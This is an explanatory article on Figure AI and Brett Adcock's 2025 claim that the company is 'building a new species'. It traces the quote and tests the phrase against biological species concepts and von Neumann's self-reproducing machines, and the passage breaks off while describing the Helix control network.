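# Brett Adcock's claim that Figure AI is "building a new species"

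## What is Figure AI, and what does it build?

Figure AI, usually called Figure, is an American company that builds humanoid robots, which are roughly the size and shape of a person, with legs, arms and hands. The entrepreneur Brett Adcock founded it in 2022 and runs it as chief executive from San Jose, California. Investors last valued it at $39 billion. In October 2025, at the software company Salesforce's annual conference, Adcock said that Figure was building "a new species". He wants its robots to do the physical work that people do now.

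### Brett Adcock

Adcock founded a recruitment company and an aircraft company before he moved into robotics. He grew up on a farm near Moweaqua, Illinois, and studied business at the University of Florida. Modern Robotics' profile *Leader spotlight* (2026) describes him as "a serial founder rather than a roboticist by training". In 2013 he and Adam Goldstein started Vettery, an online marketplace that matched job seekers with employers. The staffing group Adecco bought it for $100 million in 2018. Also in 2018, the two men founded Archer Aviation, which builds electric air taxis that take off vertically. Archer went public in 2021 at a valuation of $2.7 billion.

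Adcock left Archer after what he called a "misalignment" with its board and put $100 million of his own money into Figure, according to *Figure*, a long study of the company by an investment firm's research arm (Zou, Parikh and Segal, 2025). In 2023 he founded Cover, a security firm that uses AI to try to prevent school shootings. In 2025 he founded Hark, which makes AI software and devices, and he runs it from an office near Figure's.

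Figure's robotics expertise came from the people Adcock hired, including engineers from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple. Its first chief technology officer, Jerry Pratt, had spent 20 years as a scientist at the research institute IHMC. He later left Figure to start his own humanoid robot company, Persona.

### What the terms mean

Robots in factories and warehouses may have an arm, grippers or even legs, but few are fully humanoid, partly because engineers needed decades to make machines that walk well on two legs or handle small objects reliably, as O'Brien (2024) explained in *OpenAI wants to implant its ChatGPT-style tech into humanoid robots*. A typical factory robot is an arm bolted to the floor beside a conveyor, but a humanoid could in principle walk to a bin, take out a metal part and carry it to the machine that uses it.

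The usual argument for the human shape is that stairs, shelves, door handles and tools already suit human bodies. Zou and colleagues quote a second reason from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who says there is more data to train a robot that shares our physique. But Whitney Rockley, a venture capitalist who backs other kinds of robots, told O'Brien that humanoids were still awkward and would take "decades upon decades".

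A general-purpose robot is one that does many different jobs with the same hardware. A robot vacuum only cleans floors, but a general-purpose robot could load the dishwasher, fold the towels and, in another building, sort parcels, given new training or instructions. A human shape does not guarantee this versatility, since a humanoid that could only lift one kind of box would still be a single-purpose machine.

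The robot's generality is supposed to come from a vision-language-action model. This is a neural network (a program that engineers train on examples instead of writing out its rules) that turns camera images and instructions in words into movements. If someone asks the robot to put a bag of cookies in the drawer, the network takes in the request and the current view of the kitchen, then sends a stream of commands to the joints of the arm and fingers, adjusting them as the view changes. A conventional factory arm often repeats a path set by a programmer, so if the part is ten centimeters from its usual place, the gripper may miss it. Figure calls its family of these networks Helix.

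Training usually happens in stages. In the first, called pretraining, engineers train the network on a large, varied body of data before adapting it to particular tasks. For a household robot, the pretraining data might be videos of people opening cupboards and wiping counters in thousands of kitchens, and the narrower data used later might be recordings of the robot itself loading a dishwasher. Engineers hope that pretraining will shorten the later stage, much as a cook who has worked in many kitchens needs little time to learn a new one.

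Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance. An operator with a headset and hand controllers might steer the robot's arms while it sets plates in a rack. Robot companies can use teleoperation to record demonstrations for a network to imitate, or to let a person take over when a robot gets stuck in a warehouse aisle. But a teleoperated robot can look the same on video as one that runs on its own software, so a video is evidence about the software only if nobody was steering the robot.

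### From Figure 01 to Figure 04

Figure introduced its first robot, Figure 01, in March 2023 with a computer-generated video. By October it had a real machine that could walk, after about a year of development (Sproule, 2023, *AI is up and walking*, University of Florida). The designers had aimed for the height and weight of an average person. They ran the cables along the outside of the body so that engineers could swap motors and sensors quickly, which helped in the laboratory but was a drawback anywhere else. The first demonstrations were modest. In January 2024 Figure 01 made coffee on a spoken command, after ten hours of training on the task, and in February it moved boxes without human control at about a sixth of human speed.

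Figure 02 followed in August 2024. *Figure 02 humanoid robot is ready to get to work* (Oitzman, 2024) described it as a refinement of every part of the first design. Figure ran the cables inside the limbs and moved the battery into the torso, closer to the robot's center line. The new battery held 50% more energy. Figure also tripled the onboard computing power and fitted six cameras, along with microphones and speakers for conversation. Each hand had four fingers and a thumb, with 16 degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move). Figure intended the robot for industrial customers and tested it at a BMW car plant in South Carolina.

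Figure launched its current model, Figure 03, in October 2025, having designed it for homes as well as workplaces. Soft, washable textiles replace the hard outer parts, and foam covers the places where a moving joint could pinch someone. The robot weighs 9% less than Figure 02, and Figure wrote at the launch that the robot's main cameras deliver twice as many frames per second with a quarter of the delay.

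The larger changes are in the hands. Each palm has a camera, which keeps an object in view when the robot reaches into a cabinet and its arm blocks the cameras in its head. Figure also developed its own fingertip touch sensors because it found that existing ones wore out too easily. They can detect a force of about three grams, roughly the weight of a paperclip. This lets them sense when an object starts to slip, which matters more for a wet glass than for a cardboard box.

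The robot's size and strength, though, have hardly changed since the first generation. The numbers below for Figure 01 come from Zou and colleagues, and those for Figure 03 come from Figure's product page.

| | Figure 01 | Figure 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 5 ft 6 in (168 cm) | 5 ft 8 in (173 cm) |
| Weight | 60 kg (132 lb) | 61 kg (134 lb) |
| Payload | 20 kg (44 lb) | 20 kg (44 lb) |
| Running time on one charge | 5 hours | 5 hours |
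| Speed | 1.2 m/s (2.7 mph) | 1.2 m/s (2.7 mph) |

So the published limits are those of a smallish adult who walks at an easy pace, can lift a packed suitcase and has to stop after five hours. To work around the battery limit, Figure built a charging stand. The robot steps onto it and draws 2 kilowatts through coils in its feet, without a plug, so it can recharge in short breaks during a working day. Between the generations, Figure changed the robot's sensing, touch and production cost. It had machined most parts of Figure 02 individually. For Figure 03, it mostly switched to casting, molding and stamping, which require expensive tools at the start but then produce parts cheaply, and it set up its own factory, BotQ, to assemble the robots.

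In *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, Koetsier (2026) reported in November 2026 that Figure had fully designed its fourth-generation robot, Figure 04, and that a new hand contained more actuators (the motor units that drive the joints) than an entire robot. Adcock compares Figure 04 to the first iPhone. In early December, Modern Robotics noted that he had not given a date for showing it.

### The money

On February 29, 2024, Figure raised $675 million, its first very large sum, at a valuation of $2.6 billion. The investors included Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel's venture arm, OpenAI's startup fund, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Figure (2024) reported that the company had 80 employees at the time. O'Brien pointed out that it did not yet have a commercial product.

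On September 16, 2025, Figure (2025) announced a further funding round of more than $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $39 billion, which is the value of the whole company implied by the price of the new shares, including the new money. The valuation had risen fifteenfold in under 19 months. Parkway Venture Capital led the round, and Figure listed Brookfield Asset Management, Nvidia, Macquarie Capital, Intel Capital, LG Technology Ventures, T-Mobile Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures and Salesforce among the other investors. Salesforce therefore had a financial stake in Figure when its chief executive, Marc Benioff, hosted Adcock on stage at the conference a month later.

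This kind of valuation reflects what some investors would pay for a share of the company's future, and it is weak evidence of what the robots can do. Figure is, however, committing to real spending. In September 2026, it agreed to an initial $3.5 billion deal for computing power with Nscale, a London cloud company, with most of the chips due from the second half of 2027 onward. The deal is for much more than the cash Figure has, which Koetsier put at over $2 billion in November.

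### The partnership with OpenAI

Alongside the 2024 funding round, Figure signed a research agreement under which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would develop AI models for Figure's humanoids. OpenAI had closed its own robotics team in 2020, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the company had "started robots too early". One early result of the agreement was a demonstration in which a person asked Figure 01 for something to eat and the robot handed over an apple.

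Corey Lynch, an engineer at Figure, explained how the two halves of that system worked together, in an account that Zou and colleagues reproduce. A model trained by OpenAI received camera images and a transcript of the speech. It interpreted the request, composed the spoken reply, and chose which of several learned behaviors the robot should run. A separate network then controlled the arm and fingers to carry out the movement.

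That division helps to explain why Adcock ended the partnership in February 2025, a year after it began. *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (The Decoder, 2025) collected the reasons he gave in posts and interviews. He wrote that language models were getting smarter but also "more commoditized", and had become "the smallest piece of the puzzle". The hard part was building models that could control a robot's body at high speed, and he thought a robot company could not outsource either that work or its hardware. Later that month Figure presented Helix. Competition may also have played a part, since The Decoder noted that OpenAI was by then rebuilding its robotics team. By October 2026 OpenAI was building its own humanoid, according to *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026), and Altman was saying, as Adcock does, that the robot's "brain" is harder to create than its body.

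### The Master Plan

Figure set out its purpose when it first made its work public in March 2023. On launch day, Adcock wrote on Twitter, "One robot for every human on the planet." He also published what he called a Master Plan on the company's website. Entrepreneur's *Figure Humanoid Robot Startup Comes Out of Stealth* reported that the plan's aim was "positively affecting the future of humanity", which Adcock described as "the moral priority of our time", and that he expected it to take billions of dollars.

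Figure's design goal is more modest. The company wants to build hardware with "the physical capabilities of a non-expert human", and it measures progress by the robot's range of motion, payload, torque, speed and the energy it uses to move around. A robot that met this goal could stack shelves, but it would not replace a surgeon or a cabinetmaker.

In its early years, Figure talked mostly about jobs employers could not fill. In its 2024 funding announcement, the company cited labor shortages and work that is "undesirable or unsafe", and Adcock told the Associated Press that he could sell millions of humanoids, perhaps billions, for "work that humans are not wanting to do". Zou and colleagues summarize Figure's long-term vision as making labor optional by giving every person a humanoid. That goal is much broader, covering jobs people want to keep as well as those they avoid.

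Figure planned to start with businesses, where settings such as warehouses are fairly orderly, and move into homes later. It also ruled out military customers. By the launch of Figure 03, the company was designing its robot primarily around the home. It argued that this would also prepare the robot for the workplace, because homes vary so much that a robot able to cope with them should be able to do the widest range of paid work.

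## What did Adcock say, and when did he say it?

On October 15, 2025, Adcock said Figure was building "a new species" in a conversation with Marc Benioff at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. Many people first read the line eleven months later, when the technology site TechRadar ran it as a quote of the day, and some thought it was new.

### The date

The session was titled "Humanoid Robots & AI: Driving the New Industrial Future". Salesforce Ventures (2025), Salesforce's investment arm, listed it in a conference guide for the founders it backs. The guide scheduled the session for 11:15 a.m. to noon in the Blue Shield of California Theater, with Benioff and Adcock as the only speakers. In an entry from the same day, Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2025 Live Blog* (2025) said the theater would probably be full but that readers could watch online at 1:30 p.m. Salesforce may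 have streamed the session with a delay or moved it, but the date is the same either way.

That evening Salesforce promised to open the next day's coverage with a recap of the conversation, but its entries for October 16 don't include one. A full recording or transcript is hard to find, so Adcock's wording here comes from people who quoted him.

Adcock had used the phrase by October 28, 2025, when the business writer Bernard Marr, who attended the conference, quoted it in an article (Marr, 2025, *Dreamforce 2025 Proved The Agentic Enterprise Has Arrived*). TechRadar quoted it almost eleven months later. Marr labeled his article as sponsored by Salesforce, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm but little reason to doubt its date. Business Insider also covered the talk that October.

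TechRadar published its column *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) on September 20, 2026. The site tagged it as opinion, and a column of this kind can reuse an old quotation. Salesforce had told people leaving Dreamforce 2025 that the next conference would be in September, so a reader who learned in late September 2026 that Adcock had said this "at Dreamforce" could easily have assumed he said it at the 2026 conference instead of the 2025 one. Salesforce has since put the 2026 sessions online, and its page *Hey, AI. Meet the #1 CRM. Dreamforce is now on demand* names leaders from Nvidia, Anthropic and Siemens as Benioff's keynote guests but does not mention Adcock.

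There is no sign that Adcock used the phrase again in September 2026. He gives many interviews and may have repeated it in one, but it has been clearly traced only to the 2025 session.

### The wording

The quotation circulates in two forms. TechRadar quotes Adcock as saying "We're building a new species here". *We're building a new species, not robots*, an undated brief on the technology news site OODA Loop, also places the remark at Dreamforce 2025, but quotes him as saying "We're not building robots" and then "We're building a new species."

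These may be two excerpts from the same passage. OODA Loop put its own words between the two sentences, so Adcock may have said them one after the other or minutes apart, and either outlet could have dropped a word such as "here". Marr quoted only "a new species", the three words that all the versions share, and those are safe to attribute to Adcock. The rest is probably close to what he said, but the exact wording is uncertain.

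The longer version makes a bolder claim. Someone who says he is building a new species might just be praising a new kind of robot, much as a carmaker might call an unusual model a new breed. If he adds that the products are not robots, he is putting them in a different category. Taken literally, that would be odd from the head of a company that calls its products humanoid robots, at a session whose title also described them that way. It sounds more like he meant to distinguish Figure's machines from the factory arms that most people picture when they hear "robot".

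### The rest of the conversation

Adcock's audience had come to hear about software. Salesforce, a Figure investor, spent the conference promoting AI agents, programs that carry out office tasks such as answering customers' questions. The sales pitch for humanoids was the same, but for physical work. Marr described them as the next wave, in which agents would move from screens into the world. Later that afternoon, in the same theater, Benioff interviewed Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. According to Marr, Amodei expected disruption to jobs in coding, finance and healthcare.

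Adcock was not the only person at Dreamforce promising versatile robots. At 9:30 that morning, in a smaller venue, the heads of two other robotics companies, Skild AI and Dyna Robotics, were due to discuss the shift from narrow tasks to general-purpose intelligence. Adcock's biological language was more unusual than the ambition itself, which was common in the industry by then.

Marr's article gives the fullest account of the argument around the phrase. Marr paraphrases Adcock as saying that the new species would be "synthetic humans" that can learn, adapt and eventually do the full range of physical tasks that people do. Adcock repeated his view that creating the robot's intelligence was harder than manufacturing its body. He told Benioff that Figure's robots had already worked on a BMW production line, and that the company wanted to move from narrow, repetitive jobs like that one to general-purpose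 work.

He also argued that neural networks were the only workable approach because a humanoid has so many degrees of freedom. Figure 02's hand alone had 16. If each had only ten possible positions, the hand could take 10<sup>16</sup> poses, even without counting the arms, the legs or the object being held, and no programmer could write a rule for each one.

But neural networks are not the only option. A conventional controller calculates a movement from a model of the robot's body and the forces acting on it, rather than looking up poses in a list. This can work well for lifting a rigid box of known weight, but much less well for a crumpled towel, because engineers cannot easily write down how the cloth will fold. Adcock's argument is therefore stronger for housework than for the more predictable jobs in a factory.

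OODA Loop's brief is mostly about business. It presents the species remark as part of Adcock's plan to "redefine human labour", which it puts at half of world GDP. That estimate is a regular part of Figure's pitch and also opens the description of Sourcery's interview *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*. Adcock told Benioff that Figure 03 was "90 percent cheaper", presumably than the previous model. He also said he wanted "turbo velocity" and a very flat organization in which everyone either designs parts or writes code, and that he sat with the engineers because the company had no executive rooms.

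In the same conversation, Adcock talked about self-replicating probes spreading through the galaxy and brought up *We Are Legion (We Are Bob)*, a 2016 science fiction novel by Dennis E. Taylor. Its hero is a programmer who sells his software company, dies in an accident and wakes up more than a century later as a computer program. He becomes the mind of a space probe that can build copies of itself from materials in other star systems. Each copy starts with his memories but has a somewhat different personality, and the copies choose new names to tell one another apart.

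The novel suggests another meaning for "species". In Marr's paraphrase, the word refers to a single robot's ability to learn, adapt and handle any physical task. In Taylor's story, the machines multiply without human help and start to differ from one another, which is much closer to the biological meaning. Adcock may have had both in mind. The published accounts do not show how close together the novel and the "species" claim came up in the conversation, so the novel is only a hint about what he meant.

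Some summaries say that Adcock made a remark at Dreamforce about seven robots walking past, but the speaker was OpenAI's Sam Altman.

### Did he say he would "replace manual labor"?

The quotation in TechRadar's headline ends after "a new species here". The words that follow, "an audacious vision to replace manual labor with humanoid AI", are the site's own description. No other account of the Dreamforce session quotes Adcock as saying that he would replace manual labor. Each describes the aim in its own words. OODA Loop used "redefine", and Salesforce Ventures had advertised a talk about how humanoids would "transform the workforce".

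Adcock's statements have grown broader over time, as have Figure's stated aims. In 2023 he talked about automating jobs that are "dirty and dull and dangerous", as Sproule reported. In November 2025, a month after Dreamforce, he described humanoids as the "end state" for most physical work, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Will See Billions of Humanoids On The Planet In Our Lifetime*. Most physical work is arguably a larger category than manual labor, since few people would call nursing or dentistry manual labor.

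The headline is a fair summary of where Adcock's plan leads, but it blurs the difference between a robot being able to do a job and a robot replacing the person who does it. A hotel might have access to a humanoid that makes beds well and still employ housekeepers because they cost less, work faster or notice when a guest is ill. Marr's paraphrase is about what the robots will eventually be able to do, while TechRadar's is about what will happen to the work.

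### Reactions to the phrase

The published response was small and came mostly from people summarizing the talk. Marr called the species line "provocative" and "a striking way to frame the moment", but did not examine whether it was true. OODA Loop admired Adcock's bluntness. TechRadar was a little warier, asking under its headline whether people were ready for humanoid robots.

A personal blog, pinishv, described self-replicating humanoids as "a concrete business objective" for Figure, "Not in the distant future". It suggested that humanoids could take jobs in existing factories, gradually do more of the manufacturing, and eventually build their own successors. The writer accepted that such machines were possible in theory but explained why they would be hard to build. Marr's and OODA Loop's accounts of Dreamforce do not support so strong a claim about Figure's objectives, since neither mentions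 a plan or a deadline for robots that reproduce.

Adcock does not appear to have said publicly since then what would make humanoids a species, or whether he meant the word as more than a figure of speech. In later statements he has mostly talked about numbers, including the "billions of humanoids" he expects to see within a lifetime.

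## Can a line of robots be a species?

Figure's robots are not a species by biologists' standards, mainly because they do not reproduce. Being machines is less of an obstacle, since evolutionary theory does not require DNA, and in the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a working copy of itself. A species of robots is therefore possible in principle, but its members would have to be very different from Figure 03.

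### What biologists mean by a species

Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. The best known is the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's biological species concept, which defines a species as a group of natural populations that interbreed with one another but not with other groups. NCSE's *Species Concepts in Modern Literature* lists Mayr's concept alongside many others.

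Mayr (1996), in *What is a Species, and What is Not?*, rejected the degree of physical difference as a test of species, so looking unlike earlier machines does not bring a robot closer to being a species in his sense. Eastern and western meadowlarks look very similar and share breeding grounds across the upper Midwest. They are two species because the males sing different songs and the females respond only to their own kind, as the textbook chapter *Species Concepts* explains.

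Figure 03 fails the interbreeding test, since robots do not mate. But bacteria, many insects and some reptiles reproduce without a partner, and a strict interbreeding rule would leave them outside any species too. The Stanford entry calls this "a high price to pay", because asexual reproduction is the most common kind on Earth. Failing this test is therefore not a fair reason to reject Adcock's phrase.

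A broader definition suits robots better. The biologist Kevin de Queiroz argues that all the rival concepts treat a species as a lineage of populations evolving separately from others. *Ernst Mayr and the modern concept of species* argues for dropping reproductive isolation as a requirement while keeping Mayr's more general idea of a lineage. Critics reply that biologists still need the older concepts to decide where one lineage stops and the next begins.

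A lineage is a chain of ancestors and descendants, so belonging to one depends more on descent than on resemblance. Figure's robots closely resemble one another, but no Figure 03 is the parent of another. They are related through a shared original, like two copies of a printed book.

### What natural selection requires

Biologists also treat species as the groups that evolve. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

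1. Individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Those differences affect how well they survive and how much they reproduce.
3. Parents and offspring are alike in this respect, so that the offspring of successful individuals tend to be successful too.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) called Lewontin's conditions perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, although he went on to propose new versions. Lewontin stressed that his conditions were general. They do not specify how inheritance works, so it could be cultural instead of genetic, and they can apply to molecules or whole populations as well as to animals.

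One of his examples involves no organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information, into a solution with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying errors produced mutants. When the researchers added a substance that slowed copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes, but one resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. With unlimited materials, the original would multiply about a thousandfold in 41 minutes and the mutant more than a millionfold. The RNA evolved even though it made neither the enzyme nor its own building blocks.

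So Adcock's claim does not fail just because his robots are artificial or depend on outside supplies. But individual robots meet at most the first condition, and only weakly. Two Figure 03s will differ slightly in their parts and wear, though Figure tries to remove these differences. According to its spring 2026 production update, it inspects each robot at more than 50 points during assembly and then runs over 80 functional tests.

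The robots don't meet the other two conditions. They don't reproduce, so one that loads dishwashers perfectly can't leave more descendants than one that breaks every plate, and there are no offspring to resemble their parents.

Human control over breeding would not by itself disqualify the robots from being a species. People have chosen which dogs mate for thousands of years, and dogs still evolve because they produce the offspring themselves.

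### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine would have to be organized to reproduce itself. It could have a complete set of plans and the tools to follow them, but the new machine would also need the plans in order to reproduce. The plans would then seem to need a description of themselves, which would need its own description, and so on forever.

His solution was to use the same description in two ways. The machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, which runs the other two in order. It also carries a stored description of these three parts. Reproduction then works as follows:

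1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the description as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description symbol by symbol, without carrying out any of it.
3. The controller places the duplicate in the new machine and sets it running.

The new machine has everything it needs to repeat the process. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, as a photocopier duplicates a page. Living cells similarly use their DNA as instructions for making proteins and copy it when they divide. Von Neumann reached the general idea before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

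This design also makes evolution possible. If a machine loses a finger, its offspring will still have all their fingers, because the description has not changed. But if the copier makes a mistake when copying the description, the next machine will build from the altered version and pass it on. Most such mistakes would be harmful, but a few might help.

Von Neumann worked the scheme out in detail on an imaginary grid of squares, in a book that Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death and published in 1966. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to fixed rules that depend on its neighbors. The constructor makes new parts by changing the states of empty squares, whereas a physical machine would have to find copper, plastic and computer chips.

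Writers on space travel later applied the idea to spacecraft. A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical craft that flies to another star system, mines its asteroids or moons, and builds copies of itself that fly on to further stars. Adcock talked about this kind of machine at Dreamforce. If each probe made two copies, the tenth generation would have 1,024 probes and the fortieth about a trillion. But each probe would have to carry, or be able to make, the equivalent of mines, refineries and a chip factory.

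In engineering, a replicator's closure is the share of its parts and materials that it can make itself. The RepRap, a 3D printer that hobbyists build at home, can print many of its own plastic parts, but its owner has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer. Enthusiasts call the bought parts "vitamins", after the compounds that a human body needs but cannot make.

A robot that could make 99% of its own weight, but not its processor, would still need a supplier to make a working copy. The RNA experiment shows that evolution doesn't require full closure, but a replicator without full closure can spread only where something else provides the missing parts.

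### Who makes Figure 03?

Something fills each role in von Neumann's scheme for Figure 03, but almost all of it lies outside the robot.

| Part of von Neumann's machine | What does that job for Figure 03 |
|---|---|
| Constructor | Workers and machines at BotQ, plus outside suppliers |
| Description | Design files, production software and the trained Helix network |
| Copier | Figure's computers |
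| Controller | Figure's managers and engineers |

The robot carries part of its own description, since a copy of Helix runs on its onboard computer. Helix controls the robot's movements but does not contain the plans for its body.

Figure has brought much of its production in-house. *BotQ*, its 2025 announcement of the factory, says the company designed almost the whole robot from scratch, including the motors, sensors and battery pack, because humanoids had no established supply chain. Figure assembles the actuators, hands and batteries itself, while outside vendors make some of the individual parts. The robot uses more than three dozen types of specialized component, some of which require processes such as winding motors or making flexible screens. By spring 2026 Figure was checking parts from hundreds of suppliers.

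Metatrends' *Figure's General Purpose Robot*, an admiring account of the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's visit in early 2026, claims instead that Figure manufactures "everything" itself. Figure's own account, in which it depends on other companies, is more believable because it has little reason to exaggerate that dependence. The chips add another layer of suppliers. Figure trains its networks on Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia designs its processors but pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them.

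These arrangements give BotQ, as a factory, a modest degree of closure. The robots' own closure is close to zero, as far as outsiders can tell, because closure includes only what the replicator itself makes, and people and ordinary machines do nearly all of this work.

Adcock wants that to change. In the 2025 announcement, Figure promised that its humanoids would help build other humanoids, and said, "This will take place this year." They would assemble important components and carry materials between stations, so that Figure would not need to install conveyors. In early 2026, Diamandis reported that humanoids would join the production lines "this year", a year later than Figure had promised. He called the result "recursive self-improvement", since each better robot would help build the next.

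Figure's spring update covers more than 150 workstations and the new production rate, but it does not mention humanoids working on the lines. It lists the uses for finished robots as research, data collection, housework and developing commercial uses. In Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ*, from about the same time, Adcock says of the future factory, "We'll have robots only building robots," but gives no date beyond "eventually". Figure may have tried humanoids on some assembly tasks, but none of these accounts describes one building another.

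Other machines at BotQ help build the robots. One greases the motor gearboxes more accurately than a worker with a grease gun, and another tests battery cells and loads them into packs. Hardly anyone calls Fanuc's robot arms a species, although the Japanese company has used them to make more robot arms for decades.

Even if humanoids did all the work at BotQ, they would be doing only part of the constructor's job. They would still rely on other companies' factories for motor parts, molded plastic and processors, and on Figure's engineers for designs. Staffing the factory with humanoids would be a real achievement in automation and could lower the cost of the next robot, but the robots would still be far from matching von Neumann's machine.

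### Who decides what comes next?

Figure's engineers choose each new version, and they can abandon a bad idea completely. For its first hand, Figure copied human anatomy, with motors in the forearm pulling on tendons to move the fingers. Adcock told Sourcery that this "ended up becoming the wrong engineering choice". The engineers dropped the tendons and, to save time, put motors meant for the feet into the forearm, so the robot's wrist bent halfway up its arm. The company has built five generations of hands, including the first.

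Evolution cannot start over from scratch. Every generation of an animal has to survive with what it inherits, so old structures persist and take on new uses. Figure's engineers can think ahead, copy a competitor or order a different motor. They can also change the robot's purpose, as they did when Figure "reimagined" the third generation for the home. The robots' experience influences such decisions, because Figure tracks failures and sends the results to its engineers for hardware revisions, but people decide which failures matter and what to do about them.

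### One network for every robot

The software looks more promising as a form of heredity, since copying a trained network is easy and exact. Philosophers of biology distinguish a replicator, the thing that gets copied, from an interactor, the thing that interacts with its environment and succeeds or fails there. For animals, these are roughly the genes and the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that in natural selection, the success or failure of interactors determines which replicators spread.

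In Figure's case, the network, Helix, would be the replicator and the robot the interactor. Copies of Helix multiply as the fleet grows, but not because particular robots did well. Figure can send an updated network to the whole fleet at once, regardless of how each robot has performed.

Animals also pass traits to their offspring, not to the rest of the population. If a wolf is born with a better nose, only its descendants can inherit it, and the trait may take many generations to become common. An update to Helix changes robots that already exist and gives them all the same version, which removes the differences between individuals that selection requires.

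Bacteria are a somewhat closer parallel, because they can pass genes to neighbors as well as to offspring. Human culture is closer still, because when one cook finds a better way to chop onions, others can learn it within the hour. Diamandis emphasizes this kind of sharing, writing that once one Figure robot learns to fold laundry, every other Figure robot will know how. In the process Adcock describes, robots at customers' sites would collect data and send it to a central training system, which would return an improved network to the fleet. Engineers would still run the training and choose which version to release. A software update might teach an older robot a new way to grip a cup, but it cannot add a camera to the robot's palm.

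In the novel that Adcock mentioned at Dreamforce, the copies grow different from one another. But Figure works to keep its copies the same, which makes sense for a company that has to fix faults and promise customers consistent behavior.

### How well does the phrase fit?

The best case for "a new species" rests on the designs, not the individual robots. Figure 03 descends from Figure 02, and Figure 02 from Figure 01, in the sense that engineers kept what worked and changed what did not. Reliability improved with each version. Sourcery reported that Figure 01 ran for about an hour before a fault, Figure 02 had roughly one fault a day, and by 2026 Adcock was counting faults across the Figure 03 fleet by the week. Lewontin allowed for cultural inheritance, so a family of designs could count as evolving if people copy them with changes and keep the successful ones.

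The word "species" seems less strange if the robots share what they learn and one day build their successors. A humanoid able to do any factory job could help make more humanoids, and very few ordinary products could help make more of themselves even in theory. A supporter of Adcock could also point out that he said Figure was building a species, not that it had finished one.

But the argument about designs would also make cars, bicycles and phones species, since they too have lineages in which successful features spread and failures disappear. Adcock himself compares his robots to phones, and he told Sourcery that humanoids were still "almost in flip phones". That comparison fits Figure's current practice of planning a product, having people and suppliers make it, and replacing it with a better one.

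Beetles reproduce on their own, but Figure's robots depend on a company to make more of them. If Figure closed tomorrow, the existing robots might keep working for a while, but there would be no new ones unless another company took over the designs and suppliers.

"A new species" is a metaphor for what Adcock hopes the robots will be able to do. It would become more literal if robots held their own designs, made most of their own parts and produced copies that varied, and if the more successful versions spread. Figure has announced a plan for robots to do some of the assembly, but it does not appear to have published plans for meeting the other conditions.

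### Suleyman's "digital species"

At least one other technology executive used the word "species" this way before Adcock. In a TED talk in April 2024, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, suggested thinking of AI as "something like a new digital species". He was talking about software, not robots, and he told the audience not to take the phrase too literally. But his reasons were similar to Adcock's. He said AI systems could hold a conversation, remember, make simple plans and act on their own if people let them. Neither man based the comparison on reproduction, which a biologist would probably consider first.

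Suleyman has since focused more on warning people not to treat AI as a living thing. In an August 2025 essay, he argued that companies should build AI for people and not "to be a person". He worried that AI systems would imitate consciousness so well that users would demand rights for them, and he wrote that there was no evidence existing systems were conscious. Later that year, he argued that only biological beings can be conscious.

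The two positions do not contradict each other, since oak trees and yeast are species and few people think they are conscious. But the metaphor undermines his later message, because most people who hear "a new species" picture an animal, and animals usually have feelings. Adcock's robots may strengthen that impression because they have hands, walk around and answer when spoken to.

Whether a robot has moral standing, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, is a separate issue. Belonging to a species is not enough, since yeast belongs to one and bakers do not wrong it by killing it in the oven. It may not be necessary either. If a machine could suffer, its pain would matter even if it had no relatives and could never reproduce. The philosopher Peter Singer and many others base moral standing on the capacity to suffer or feel pleasure, and a robot's ability to copy itself is not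 evidence of either.

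## How do the robots learn to move and work?

Figure's robots learn mainly by imitating people. At first the company recorded people controlling the robots remotely, and since 2025 it has moved toward videos of people doing chores and other everyday work. Helix, the family of networks that learns from these recordings, has three layers that run at different speeds. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one sets the movements, and the fastest keeps the robot upright.

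### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone asks a Figure 03 to put the towel in the basket. Figure explained how its robots handle this kind of request in two technical posts. Figure's *Helix* (February 2025) covers a version that controlled only the upper body, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) covers one that controls the whole robot. In the newer version, the request passes through three layers:

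1. System 2 takes in the words and the camera's view, identifies the towel and the basket, and sets a goal. It passes the goal on as a latent vector, a list of numbers that means something to the next layer but not to a person reading it.
2. System 1 combines the vector with fresh readings from the head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip sensors and joints. It then sets a target position for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers.
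3. System 0 compares those targets with the robot's actual posture and motion, and sends commands to the motors. If the robot leans over the basket and its weight shifts, this layer adjusts the rest of the body to keep it from falling.

The layers repeat their steps until the towel is in the basket. In the first Helix, System 2 produced a new vector seven to nine times a second. A robot walking at Figure 03's top speed of 1.2 meters per second covers 13 to 17 centimeters between those updates, far enough to miss the basket. System 1 sets new targets every five milliseconds. The robot moves only 6 millimeters in that time, so System 1 can correct the reach while System 2 is still processing the last picture.

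| Layer | Updates per second | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 (scene and words) | 7–9 | 7 billion | Internet text and images, then about 500 hours of teleoperated robots |
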